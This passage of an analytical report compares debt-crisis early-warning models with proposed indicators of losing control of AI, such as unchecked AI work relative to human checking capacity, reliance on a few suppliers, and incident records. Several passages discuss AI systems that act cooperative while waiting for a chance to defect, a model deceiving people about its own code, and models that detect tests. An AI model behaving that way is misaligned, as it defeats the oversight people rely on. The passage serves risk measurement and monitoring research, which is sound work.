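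None of these loops would cause a collapse within days, because the uncooperative share can change only as new AI labour replaces old. Even if all new AI labour were uncooperative, the share would take five months to rise from 25% to 78%. A faster collapse would require systems already in use to change their behaviour together, as systems that wait for an opportunity might. Some of these waiting systems would count as cooperative until they acted, unless a later audit could detect their intentions. If those systems did 30% of all AI labour, the uncooperative share could rise from 5% to 35% in a day without any change in leakage.

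## Which early indicators of debt crises proved reliable?

Economists have tried to forecast debt crises since at least the 1970s, and they now have hundreds to learn from. The most reliable indicators have been a country's history of crises, its income, its debts to foreigners, and its payments on those debts relative to its reserves. Forecasters can use these to separate risky countries from safe ones fairly well. Predicting which risky country will have a crisis next is much harder, and even good models usually give more false alarms than correct ones.

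### Three ways to make a forecast

The simplest method is to monitor each indicator separately. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) monitored indicators that tend to behave unusually before a currency crisis. When one crossed a threshold, they treated it as a signal that a crisis might follow within 24 months. Their best indicators were exports, output, share prices, the gap between the real exchange rate and its trend, and the ratio of the money supply to reserves.

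Suppose researchers have 500 months of data, and in 50 of them a crisis was no more than two years away. Exports had fallen by more than 5% in 30 of those 50 months and in 90 of the other 450. This signal therefore appeared in 60% of the months before a crisis and in 20% of the other months. Dividing 20% by 60% gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.33. Researchers try many thresholds for each indicator and keep the one with the lowest ratio. They then add up the signals from all the indicators, giving more weight to those with low ratios.

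A low ratio can be misleading, though. Suppose exports had fallen by more than 20% in three of the 50 months before a crisis and in three of the 450 quiet months. The ratio would be only 0.11, but a forecaster who waited for such a fall would miss 94% of the pre-crisis months. *Fitting and Forecasting Sovereign Defaults using Multiple Risk Signals* (Savona and Vezzoli, 2015) avoids this problem by choosing the threshold for its combined index that gives the biggest difference between the share of crises caught and the false alarm rate. In the example, that difference is 40 percentage points for the 5% threshold and about five points for the 20% threshold.

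A logit model combines several indicators into one probability. It multiplies each indicator by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a chance of a crisis:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

A score of −2 gives a 12% chance of a crisis, −1 gives 27%, and 0 gives 50%. Researchers choose the weights that best fit past crises. Unless they add terms for combinations of indicators, each indicator changes the score by the same amount whatever the others are. This is a drawback because many dangers come from combinations. For example, short-term debt matters much more when reserves are low.

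Decision trees can find such combinations by sorting countries with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt is above a certain level, and then counting how often the countries in each group had a crisis. Manasse and Roubini (2009) used this method in *"Rules of Thumb" for Sovereign Debt Crises* and found that some governments in crisis owed too much, others were short of cash, and others faced wider economic problems. As Savona and Vezzoli report, the riskiest group, with debts above 49.7% of GDP and inflation above 10.5%, had about a 67% chance of a crisis. Countries short of cash sometimes had only moderate debts, but their short-term debt was more than 130% of their reserves at a time of political uncertainty and tight international credit.

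Mexico shows how quickly a country can cross such a threshold. Its tesobonos, short-term bonds linked to the dollar, rose from about 13% of its reserves at the end of March 1994 to nearly 300% in December. Annual figures would have shown nothing alarming in this ratio until the crisis had begun.

### Why a model needs testing on later crises

Anyone who searches through enough indicators will find some that seem to have predicted past crises. Suppose there have been ten crises, and a researcher tries 100 indicators that are each as random as a coin toss. About five of them will have given a warning before at least eight of the ten crises, but those five will give a warning before only about half of the next ten. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data that will not recur.

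An out-of-sample test exposes overfitting by judging a model on events not used to build it. Savona and Vezzoli compared how well several models fitted past crises with how well they forecast later ones, as did Hellwig (2021) in the IMF working paper *Predicting Fiscal Crises*. Both studies used the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen crisis case above a randomly chosen quiet one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

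| Study | Method | AUROC when fitted with hindsight | AUROC on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savona and Vezzoli | Signals | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Savona and Vezzoli | Logit | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Savona and Vezzoli | Single decision tree | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Savona and Vezzoli | Their own tree | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Hellwig, advanced and emerging economies | Logit | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Hellwig, advanced and emerging economies | Single decision tree | 0.82 | 0.69 |
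| Hellwig, low-income countries | Logit | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Hellwig, low-income countries | Single decision tree | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Every method did worse on later years, and single trees lost the most accuracy. In low-income countries, a tree that explained the past very well forecast no better than a coin toss. Savona and Vezzoli grew thousands of trees, each time leaving out some countries, averaged the forecasts, and fitted one simple tree to the averages. This final tree held up best, but its lead over logit in later years was small enough to be due to chance.

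Hindsight can also bias a test that looks fair. Savona and Vezzoli report that their tree caught 88% of the crises between 1991 and 2010, with false alarms in 36% of quiet cases. But they chose the alarm threshold that worked best in those same years, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. This doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They also date Mexico's crisis to 1995 and predict it from 1994 figures. The peso collapsed on 20 December 1994, so year-end figures would already have reflected the collapse.

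Hellwig warns about similar leaks. If researchers train a model on data from Spain in 2009 and test it on Portugal in 2009, the training data already contains information about conditions that year. Even choosing indicators by judgement is risky, because economists remember the latest crises and know which indicators would have predicted them.

### What happened in the IMF test

Hellwig's study is the most thorough of these tests. It covers 188 countries and their 418 fiscal crises between 1980 and 2016. A crisis could be a default or restructuring, an unusually large rescue loan, a hidden default through high inflation or unpaid domestic bills, or a loss of access to markets. Under this broad definition, about two-thirds of low-income countries are in crisis at any given time. The models had to predict whether a country not in crisis would enter one within two years.

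For each year from 2001 to 2015, Hellwig built a new model from earlier data only. To forecast from 2008 figures, for example, the model could learn only from figures up to 2006, because nobody yet knew the full outcome of forecasts from 2007. The test contained 1,878 country-years, of which 301 (16%) preceded a crisis. The share was 10% in advanced and emerging economies and 30% in low-income countries.

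The models were compared with a rule of thumb that uses no economic data. It averages how often the country has entered a crisis in the past with how often all countries have. If a country entered a crisis in 10% of past years and the figure for all countries was 6%, the rule gives it about a 15% chance over two years. In advanced and emerging economies, this rule had an AUROC of 0.744. A logit model with ten standard economic indicators scored 0.714, and one that could pick from 748 indicators scored 0.748. So after years of work, standard models predicted crises only about as well as past crisis rates alone.

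A random forest did better, with an AUROC of 0.802. Hellwig's forest averaged the forecasts of 3,000 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data and limited to a random selection of indicators at each split. Each tree overfits differently, so averaging cancels out many of the errors. Two other machine learning methods scored about 0.77.

The random forest did not clearly beat the rule of thumb in low-income countries, where it scored 0.705 against 0.695. It also improved the ranking of countries much more than the probabilities it gave them. By a standard measure of the gap between forecast probabilities and what happened, its average error in advanced and emerging economies was 0.088, against 0.089 for the rule of thumb. The forest would therefore help an investor decide which ten countries to watch, but would barely help a finance minister estimate the chance of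 a crisis at home.

Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, also found that machine learning beat older methods and that combining several models worked best. They studied banking crises in 15 European countries. The sample included only 15 crises, and several of the differences between methods were small enough to be due to chance.

### Which indicators helped

The most important indicators were largely the same across the machine learning methods. Income per person came first in the random forest, followed by how often a country had been in crisis and how long ago its last crisis was. Public debt owed to foreigners and the repayments due on it relative to reserves were also in the top ten. The current account and the quality of the government's bureaucracy were useful too.

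Deficits, government spending, revenue, economic growth, oil prices and world interest rates added little predictive power. Public debt helped predict crises only if the government owed it to foreigners, which fits the case of Japan.

The population's age structure was among the strongest predictors in the random forest, perhaps because poorer countries tend to have more children for each adult of working age. Hellwig stresses that such indicators are not necessarily causes. They can still warn of a crisis, but changing them may not prevent it.

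The exact ranks are also less informative than they look, because a random forest divides credit among indicators that measure nearly the same thing. Reserves in months of imports, for example, ranked only 50th because several ratios of debt payments to reserves contained much of the same information.

Two of Hellwig's models show whether a country's risk of a debt crisis rises or falls with the number of years since its last one, and in both it falls. This is evidence against treating a long calm as a bad sign, a question that the histories of Mexico, Greece and Lebanon could not settle.

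A country can look safer after a long calm even if its own risk hasn't changed. Suppose half of all countries have a 10% chance of a crisis each year and the other half have a 1% chance. The average risk is 5.5%. After ten years, about 35% of the risky countries and 90% of the safe ones will still be calm, so the average risk among calm countries will have fallen to 3.5%, because they are now mostly safe ones. A long calm is therefore reassuring when we know little else about a country, but less so when we can see its foreign debt rising and its reserves falling.

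### Where the studies agree and disagree

Reserves are the indicator with the broadest support. The first split in Savona and Vezzoli's decision tree is whether short-term debt is more than about 85% of reserves. The tree uses only five of 27 possible indicators and is based on data from 66 emerging economies and four European ones from 1975 to 2010. The next most important indicator is whether the country has defaulted before, which fits the pattern of "serial default" that Reinhart and colleagues described. Countries with a past default and high short-term debt were at risk even when other conditions were fairly good.

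Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos (2012) reviewed more than 80 earlier papers and found that international reserves and the real exchange rate had the best record of predicting crises. They then tested whether indicators from those papers could explain which countries the crisis of 2008–09 hit hardest. Countries with larger reserves in 2007 did better by several measures. This is good evidence because the indicators came from studies of earlier crises.

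*Predicting Sovereign Debt Crises* (Dawood, Horsewood and Strobel, 2017) found that reserves and the current account gave their first warning nearly two years before a crisis on average, while an overvalued currency gave only about seven months' notice. But even reserves gave a warning before only 54% of crises.

Researchers agree less on the exact danger level. Manasse and Roubini put the threshold for the ratio of short-term debt to reserves at 130%, while Savona and Vezzoli put it at 85%, with another threshold in their tree at 128%. At a ratio of 100%, a country could just repay a year's debts if all lending stopped, so any threshold near that level makes sense. The exact values depend on which crises are in the data.

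A clearer example is that Savona and Vezzoli's tree also treats countries differently when US Treasury bills pay more than 9.795%. US rates have not been that high since the 1980s, so this part of the tree mostly describes the debt crises early in that decade.

The studies also disagree about economic growth. Growth was of little use in Hellwig's models, but it was the main reason Savona and Vezzoli's tree gave Greece and Ireland a 20% risk in 2010, when their economies were shrinking fast. The tree gave Portugal and Spain a risk of only about 0.5%. Savona and Vezzoli saw these low estimates as a success because neither country had a crisis that year, but Portugal needed a rescue in 2011. Growth may be a useful warning when a crisis is only months away, but less useful two years ahead.

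The real exchange rate was among the best indicators for Kaminsky and colleagues but not for Hellwig, probably because they were predicting different things. An overvalued currency makes a devaluation likely, but a government can devalue without defaulting, as Britain did in 1992.

Dawood and colleagues argue that each region needs its own model. They studied 38 countries and found that debt levels were the best warning signs in Western Europe, while trade, reserves and foreign investment mattered more in Latin America and Africa. Their regional models fitted the past better than a global one, so they dropped the global model before testing the others on later years. But a model with fewer countries to explain will almost always fit the past better. Hellwig tested the question on later years and found that putting all countries into one model did not make predictions worse overall.

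The model for Western Europe shows the danger of small samples. It used nine indicators to explain four crisis years, and it fitted all four with no false alarms. In the test from 2006 to 2012, it missed one of the region's three new crises.

Their success rates also depend on what counts as a prediction. The global logit model identified 87% of past crisis years but only 54% of the years in which a crisis began, which is the relevant figure for early warning. It is easier to predict that a country already in crisis will stay in one, particularly since IMF loans are both one of the model's indicators and part of its definition of a crisis.

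### Do tests of debt sustainability help?

Economists have another set of tests for whether a government's debts are sustainable. Some check whether debt returns to a normal level over time. Others check whether revenue and spending move together in the long run, or whether the government runs a larger surplus when its debt rises. Mersmann and Westermann, in *Are Theory-Based Debt Sustainability Indicators Useful for Predicting Crises?*, applied seven such tests to 31 countries. They used 35 years of data at a time, then checked whether the country defaulted or restructured its debt in the following five years.

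The tests were nearly useless for forecasting. The test of whether debt drifts classified debt as unsustainable before 96% of crises, but also in 94% of cases where no crisis followed. The best test, an extended version of the one that measures how surpluses respond to debt, gave a warning before 78% of crises and in 51% of cases where none followed. The chance of a crisis after such a warning was 13.8%, compared with 9.4% overall.

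One test, which checks whether changes in debt tend to settle down, was right 76% of the time but was a poor guide to coming crises. Crises followed in only 79 of the 837 cases, so a forecaster who never gave a warning would have been right 91% of the time. A crisis was also slightly less likely when the test gave a warning than when it gave none.

Mersmann and Westermann don't conclude that the theory behind the tests is wrong. A government's budgets over 35 years may show that it can eventually pay its debts, but lenders can still refuse to roll them over next month. Other governments fail the tests and keep borrowing for many years.

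### Do countries recover more slowly before a crisis?

In Battu's model, human skills recover more slowly from small setbacks as they approach a tipping point. Scientists call this critical slowing down and have looked for it in lakes, climates and markets. It would be an attractive warning sign because people could use it without knowing where the tipping point is.

Suppose that a disturbance to a market shrinks by half each month, so an eighth of it remains after three months. If it shrinks by only 10% each month, 73% remains. New disturbances then add to what is left of the old ones, so an observer can look for monthly figures that are more like the previous month's and for fluctuations with about four times the variance.

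The evidence from finance is weak. Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang (2019) found consistent signs of slowing down before the stock market crash of October 1987, but mixed or insignificant results for the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the crisis of 2008. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that share prices became more variable before crashes but did not recover more slowly. They concluded that the crashes were probably not tipping points of this kind.

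These studies concern stock markets, which produce new prices every day. Debt crises are harder to study because most figures on government finances are quarterly or annual. With 20 yearly observations, a researcher could hardly tell whether 50% or 70% of a disturbance remained after a year. A currency peg also removes the fluctuations that the method needs. Lebanon's exchange rate barely moved for two decades, so researchers could not measure how quickly it recovered from disturbances. And if lenders panic only because they expect each other to panic, a crisis can begin without the economy first becoming slower to recover.

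### Why forecasts stay weak

Self-fulfilling panics limit how well anyone can forecast crises, even with perfect information about a country's finances. Suppose that 100 out of 200 countries are in the crisis zone, where each has a 10% chance of a panic this year, and that the other 100 are completely safe. A forecaster who knows exactly which countries are in the zone can only give each of them a 10% risk. If ten of them have a crisis, the forecaster has ranked those ten above the 100 safe countries but level with the 90 that avoided one by luck, so the AUROC is only 0.76, which is close to the scores of real models. A mediocre score can therefore occur because chance decides much of the outcome, as well as because the model is bad.

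Governments and lenders also react to danger, which can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If a model correctly identifies ten countries on course for a crisis and four of their governments act in time, its record will show six successes and four false alarms. But forecasters can easily use this to excuse real errors. In the test by Dawood and colleagues, the signals method gave warnings in 39% of the South and East Asian cases in which no debt crisis occurred. They argue that these were not really false alarms because debt in China, India and South Korea was worrying. Counting a warning as correct whenever debt is worrying would make the method almost impossible to prove wrong.

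Crises are also rare, so tests often include very few of them. Only four new crises began in the years that Dawood and colleagues set aside for testing, and both the signals method and their best version of logit caught three. A method that catches three out of four could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The difference in false alarms is more informative because there were many more quiet years. Logit gave false alarms in at most 13% of quiet cases in any region, while the signals method gave them in 19% to 39%.

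Finally, the next crisis may not resemble the last. Hellwig cites studies showing that the warning systems of the time failed to predict the Asian crises of the 1990s and the global crisis of 2008. Edison is more favorable to the signals method in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, finding that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, despite several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, those weaknesses include many false alarms and an inability to predict exactly when a crisis would come. These findings are compatible, since a method can do better than guessing and still miss many important crises.

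### How often is an alarm right?

A model with an AUROC of about 0.8, like Hellwig's random forest, might catch 70% of crises and give false alarms in 25% of quiet cases. That sounds quite good. But how far we should trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common crises are in the first place. In Hellwig's test it was 16%. The table shows what the same signal would do in 1,000 country-years at that base rate and at a base rate of 1%:

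| | Base rate of 16% | Base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that precede a crisis | 160 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 112 | 7 |
| Missed crises | 48 | 3 |
| False alarms | 210 | 248 |
| Chance of a crisis after an alarm | 35% | 3% |
| Chance of a crisis without an alarm | 7% | 0.4% |

The signal gives about two false alarms for every correct one at the higher base rate and about 35 at the lower one. It distinguishes crises from quiet years equally well in both columns, but when crises are rare, nearly all the alarms come from quiet years because there are so many more of them.

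An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap. Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss of 100 if a crisis came. It would be worth paying up to 35 for it after an alarm with a 35% chance of being right, but only about 3 after an alarm with a 3% chance. A government might therefore respond to a weak alarm by borrowing for longer periods or adding to its reserves, but not by restricting bank withdrawals, which could start the panic it fears. Savona and Vezzoli point out that false alarms can frighten investors and damage a country's reputation, so a public warning is riskier than a private one.

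*EFSD Early Warning System* (2024), from the Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, describes new tools for predicting currency crises. For very rare events, a modest improvement in such tools would not be enough. If the base rate is 1%, a signal that catches 70% of crises would have to cut its false alarm rate from 25% to about 1.3% for 35% of its alarms to be correct. Nobody knows the base rate for a large-scale loss of control of AI, which has never happened.

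## What in AI corresponds to debt, reserves and refinancing needs?

A country's short-term debt and its reserves are both sums of money, so analysts can divide one by the other. Reliance on AI has no common unit, but researchers and companies have begun to measure parts of it. A useful counterpart to a debt indicator must be measurable now, mean the same thing in different organisations, and be checkable against actual outcomes.

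### Debt that could fall due at once

Unchecked AI work causes no trouble while people trust the AI. If they discover a serious fault, they may suddenly have to check or redo all of it. The closest counterpart to short-term debt relative to reserves is therefore

ratio = W/(C × t)

W is the amount of AI work in vital tasks that people would have to check or redo. C is the amount they could check or redo each day without that AI, and t is the number of days before the delay does serious harm. Suppose a bank's payment software contains 50,000 AI-written changes that nobody has properly checked. Twenty engineers can each check 25 changes a day, and the bank can run on a backup system for 30 days. The engineers could check 15,000 changes in that time, so the ratio W/(C × t) is about 3.3. If the backup could run for 100 days, the ratio would be 1. A longer-lasting backup gives the bank more time,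 as longer-term bonds do for a government.

Meng's leverage ratio, which compares unverified AI-assisted work with people's unaided ability, is similar but leaves out the time available. An organisation could estimate W from its own records. Most published evidence is about C and comes from medicine and software.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and co-authors compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors had done without AI, some before AI came into routine use and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, according to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning. Because the study only compared two periods, a change in patients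 or workload could explain part of the fall. Sánchez regards such evidence as a reason for more research, not as proof.

A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

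| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. Their results also make a large loss of skill unlikely, though a smaller loss is still quite possible. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% drop to a 12% rise. By comparison, the fall that Budzyń and co-authors reported amounts to a 27% drop in the odds of finding an adenoma.

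The Norwegian trial is less reassuring about AI that people find useful. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI, so they had little reason to depend on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but they studied only six doctors. None of these studies shows what happens to people who use AI for a whole career.

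The last phase of the Norwegian trial was rather like a drill, because the doctors had to work without an AI tool they had been using. It was an easy drill, since the doctors knew the AI would be removed and their clinics had not cut staff because of it. A harder drill would be to switch off an AI system at short notice in a department that had come to rely on it, and record how much work people completed.

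An accidental outage would provide the same information if someone recorded how much work people completed and how soon the backlog became dangerous. This would measure C and t directly under realistic conditions, and hospitals could compare results.

### Who checks AI-written code?

At software companies, a programmer typically proposes a code change in a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change goes in. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on a study of more than 700 software firms that adopted AI coding agents. The number of pull requests rose by 23%, and the share of workers who review them rose by 14%. If the firms stayed the same size, each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests to review. The time from submission to acceptance grew by 49%, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often.

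These figures show reviewers under strain but suggest they were still doing their job, since people who had given up would approve changes quickly and send few back. It would be more worrying if the volume of code kept rising while review times and requests for changes both fell. That could mean that the code had improved or that nobody was reading it, and someone would have to plant errors to find out which.

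Firms can also use AI to review code. By March 2026, AI wrote 23.3% of review comments in the study of 700 firms. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

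In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents can now achieve every goal of human review faster and more cheaply. He thinks requiring humans to approve everything AI writes gives no meaningful assurance and can't keep up with the volume. If he is right, AI reviewers greatly increase an organisation's checking capacity.

Whether AI reviewers count as reserves depends on what has gone wrong. An AI reviewer may be excellent at catching ordinary mistakes, but if people suspect that a model is deceiving them, they can't rely on its reviews of its own code. Similarly, the gross reserves of Lebanon's central bank looked ample because they included dollars that it owed to others. We should therefore calculate both gross checking capacity, which includes the AI system under suspicion, and net capacity, which excludes it. If a company's engineers can review 200 changes a day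 and its AI system can review 1,800, its gross capacity is 2,000 and its net capacity is 200.

### A backlog that people can count

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search software for security flaws, provides an unusually detailed public record of AI work waiting for humans. Someone has to check whether each finding is a real flaw, and the software's maintainers then have to fix those that are. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to maintainers, and its public register listed 217 as fixed.

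People had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by then, up from 5,008 in late August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). At that rate, about 20 a day, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if no new ones arrived. But new ones were arriving much faster. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a security company, counted 11,813 more findings and only 15 more fixes between early September and early November. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. It now also lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves.

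The number of fixes is less certain than the number of findings. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the register listed as fixed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without appearing in the register.

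People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Reviewers confirmed 94% of the candidates they examined. But when Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic, he concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. One project may not be typical, but the difference shows why counts of "checked" findings may not be comparable between organisations.

The backlog shows how slowly people can check AI's work, but not how much they depend on it. Nobody relies on a flaw report that is still waiting to be read, but a payment system may be running on AI-written code that nobody has read.

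### New tasks and expired checks

A government's financing needs for the year are its deficit plus the debt that matures. The obvious counterpart to the deficit is the rate at which people hand new tasks to AI. The counterpart to maturing debt is less obvious. When a developer replaces a model, earlier checks of the old one lose much of their value, so the organisation has to decide again whether to trust AI with each task. If S is the number of tasks it has already handed over, n is the number it adds in a year, and u is the number of times a year that the model changes, then

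tasks to check each year = n + uS

Suppose a company has handed 100 tasks to an AI model, adds 20 a year, and has to check each task when it is handed over and again whenever the model changes. If the model changes every two years, the company has about 70 checks to do each year. If it changes three times a year, there are about 320, few of them for new tasks. The second case resembles a country with moderate debt that has to roll all of it over every few months. Frequent replacement is a good defence against AI systems that wait for a chance to defect, but it requires many more checks. Most companies could skip these checks for years without visible harm.

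We have some figures for new tasks. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents drafted 17% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The monthly number drafted by agents rose about sixfold to 110 million, doubling roughly every ten weeks. These figures also imply that total pull requests, including those people started, grew about two and a half times. However, the totals give a spelling correction in a hobby project the same weight as a change to a hospital's software.

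Deadlines for fixing flaws are also getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company would wait 30 days, instead of 90, before publishing serious flaws it had reported. Anthropic's reason is that other people's AI is increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Suppose a maintainer receives 30 serious reports at once and can fix ten a month. She would meet a 90-day deadline, but with the same workload and a 30-day deadline, she would still have 20 flaws to fix when time ran out. Anthropic says it will agree on longer timelines for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, which is similar to a lender extending a loan.

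### Is total AI use a good measure?

A government's total debt was a weak predictor of crises, and total AI use will probably be one too, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). A survey by the software company JetBrains put the share across the industry at 47% (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. These figures could all be correct, because the first measures lines of code in one company, the second is based on survey answers, and the third is the share of projects that use agents at all.

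The amount of AI activity is also a poor guide to its effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that three generations of AI tools had together increased the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding by DORA, a group that studies software delivery, that organisations using more AI delivered software faster but less reliably. DORA describes AI as a multiplier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

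One company might have AI write 80% of its code, with an independent team testing it and engineers able to restore the previous version within an hour. Another might have AI write only 20%, including a billing system that no employee understands. The second company is riskier even though it uses less AI, much as Lebanon is riskier than Japan despite having less debt.

Public debt predicted crises only when the government owed it to foreigners. The nearest AI counterpart is reliance on a few outside suppliers that an organisation can't easily replace. In Meng's model, a crisis is more likely when a few AI systems dominate the market, because their users then suffer the same errors at the same time. Meng measures this concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Four equal suppliers give 0.25, while one supplier with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. The measure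 is easy to calculate from usage data, but it will understate the danger if rival models share the same faults.

### Incident records, oversight and resources

A history of crises was among the best predictors of another debt crisis. The counterpart in AI is the incident record of a developer or an organisation that uses AI. A country's default is hard to hide, but the number of AI incidents a company reports depends on how hard it searches for them. Anthropic, for example, says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A company that had never searched for such issues could report none and appear much safer.

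The quality of a government's bureaucracy also helped to predict crises, so the strength of an organisation's oversight might help to predict a loss of control of AI. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Written standards can exist without anyone following them, so an audit would be more informative than a survey. The engineering method that Barrett and colleagues use suggests that auditors could introduce a harmless fault and check whether supervisors notice it, understand it and correct it in time. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet have evidence on whether their framework would work for far more capable AI.

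Income per person was the strongest predictor in Hellwig's random forest. The AI counterpart might be an organisation's money and staff for fixing problems. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A volunteer who maintains a free program can't increase their capacity so easily. But resources may not make an organisation safer overall, because a rich company can also afford to hand far more work to AI.

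### How the candidates compare

The outcomes in the last column are ones that researchers could collect now. None of them is a large-scale loss of control.

| Debt indicator | AI counterpart | Measurable now? | Comparable? | Outcomes to check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term debt relative to reserves | AI work that people might have to check or redo, relative to what they could do in time | Partly, from review records and tests of unaided skill | Only for similar tasks | Missed polyps, software failures |
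| Financing needs | New tasks, plus old ones to re-check when the model changes | New tasks yes, expired checks rarely | Within one platform, such as GitHub | Failures after model updates |
| Debt to foreigners | Reliance on a few outside suppliers | Yes, with usage data | Fairly well | Harm from supplier outages |
| Crisis history | Incident record | Only what companies find and disclose | Poorly | Later incidents |
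| Quality of bureaucracy | Strength of oversight | Roughly, by survey | Only with a standard audit | Faults that supervisors miss |
| Income per person | Money and staff for fixing problems | Yes | Yes | Time taken to fix flaws |
| Total debt | Total AI use | Yes | No, because definitions differ | Releases, reliability of software |

The ratio in the first row comes closest to what made debt indicators useful, because it compares what could go wrong with the means to deal with it. It is also one of the hardest to measure, because a company can count its AI-written code automatically but has to interrupt its normal work to learn how well it would manage without AI.

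### No crises to learn from

Hellwig's study of debt included 418 crises. There has been no large-scale loss of control of AI, so nobody can use past cases to calculate an AUROC, choose a danger threshold or weight the indicators. Even with many crises to learn from, the debt studies disagree about the exact danger level for short-term debt. A ratio of 1 is a sensible starting point for AI, but only because of what the ratio means, since there are no past cases to support it.

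Years without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose 1,000 companies rely on AI for three years and none loses control of it. If their risks are independent, we have 3,000 company-years of evidence and can be 95% confident that each company's annual risk is below about 0.1%. But if they all use the same model and would fail together, we have only three years of evidence and can rule out, with the same confidence, only an annual risk above about 63%.

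In the meantime, researchers can test the indicators on smaller failures. For example, they could check whether companies with a high ratio of unchecked AI work to checking capacity are more likely to have a serious software outage. If 20% of these companies had one in a year, compared with 10% of the others, a study would need about 200 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The study of 700 software firms shows that samples of this size are available.

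An indicator that predicts outages might still fail to predict a loss of control, just as an overvalued currency is a better sign of a coming devaluation than of a default. Small failures probably reveal most about dependence and unchecked trust, where a large failure might have the same causes as a small one. They reveal much less about AI systems that behave well while they wait for an opportunity.

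Organisations would still benefit from recording these figures before anything goes wrong. Frankel and Saravelos could test older warning signs on the 2008–09 crisis because countries had already published their reserves for 2007. If companies start measuring their checking capacity only after a serious failure, researchers will have to reconstruct the earlier figures when they already know what happened.

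## Can safety tests and incident records give warning?

People have to judge whether an AI system has hidden goals by how it behaves in tests and in real use, because counts of unchecked work can't show this. Both kinds of evidence grew quickly in 2026, but AI models often suspect they are being tested, which makes good test results harder to interpret.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the think tank IST. They borrowed the method from US intelligence analysts, who used it during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts list indicators, or signs that would suggest trouble, in advance and then look for documented cases.

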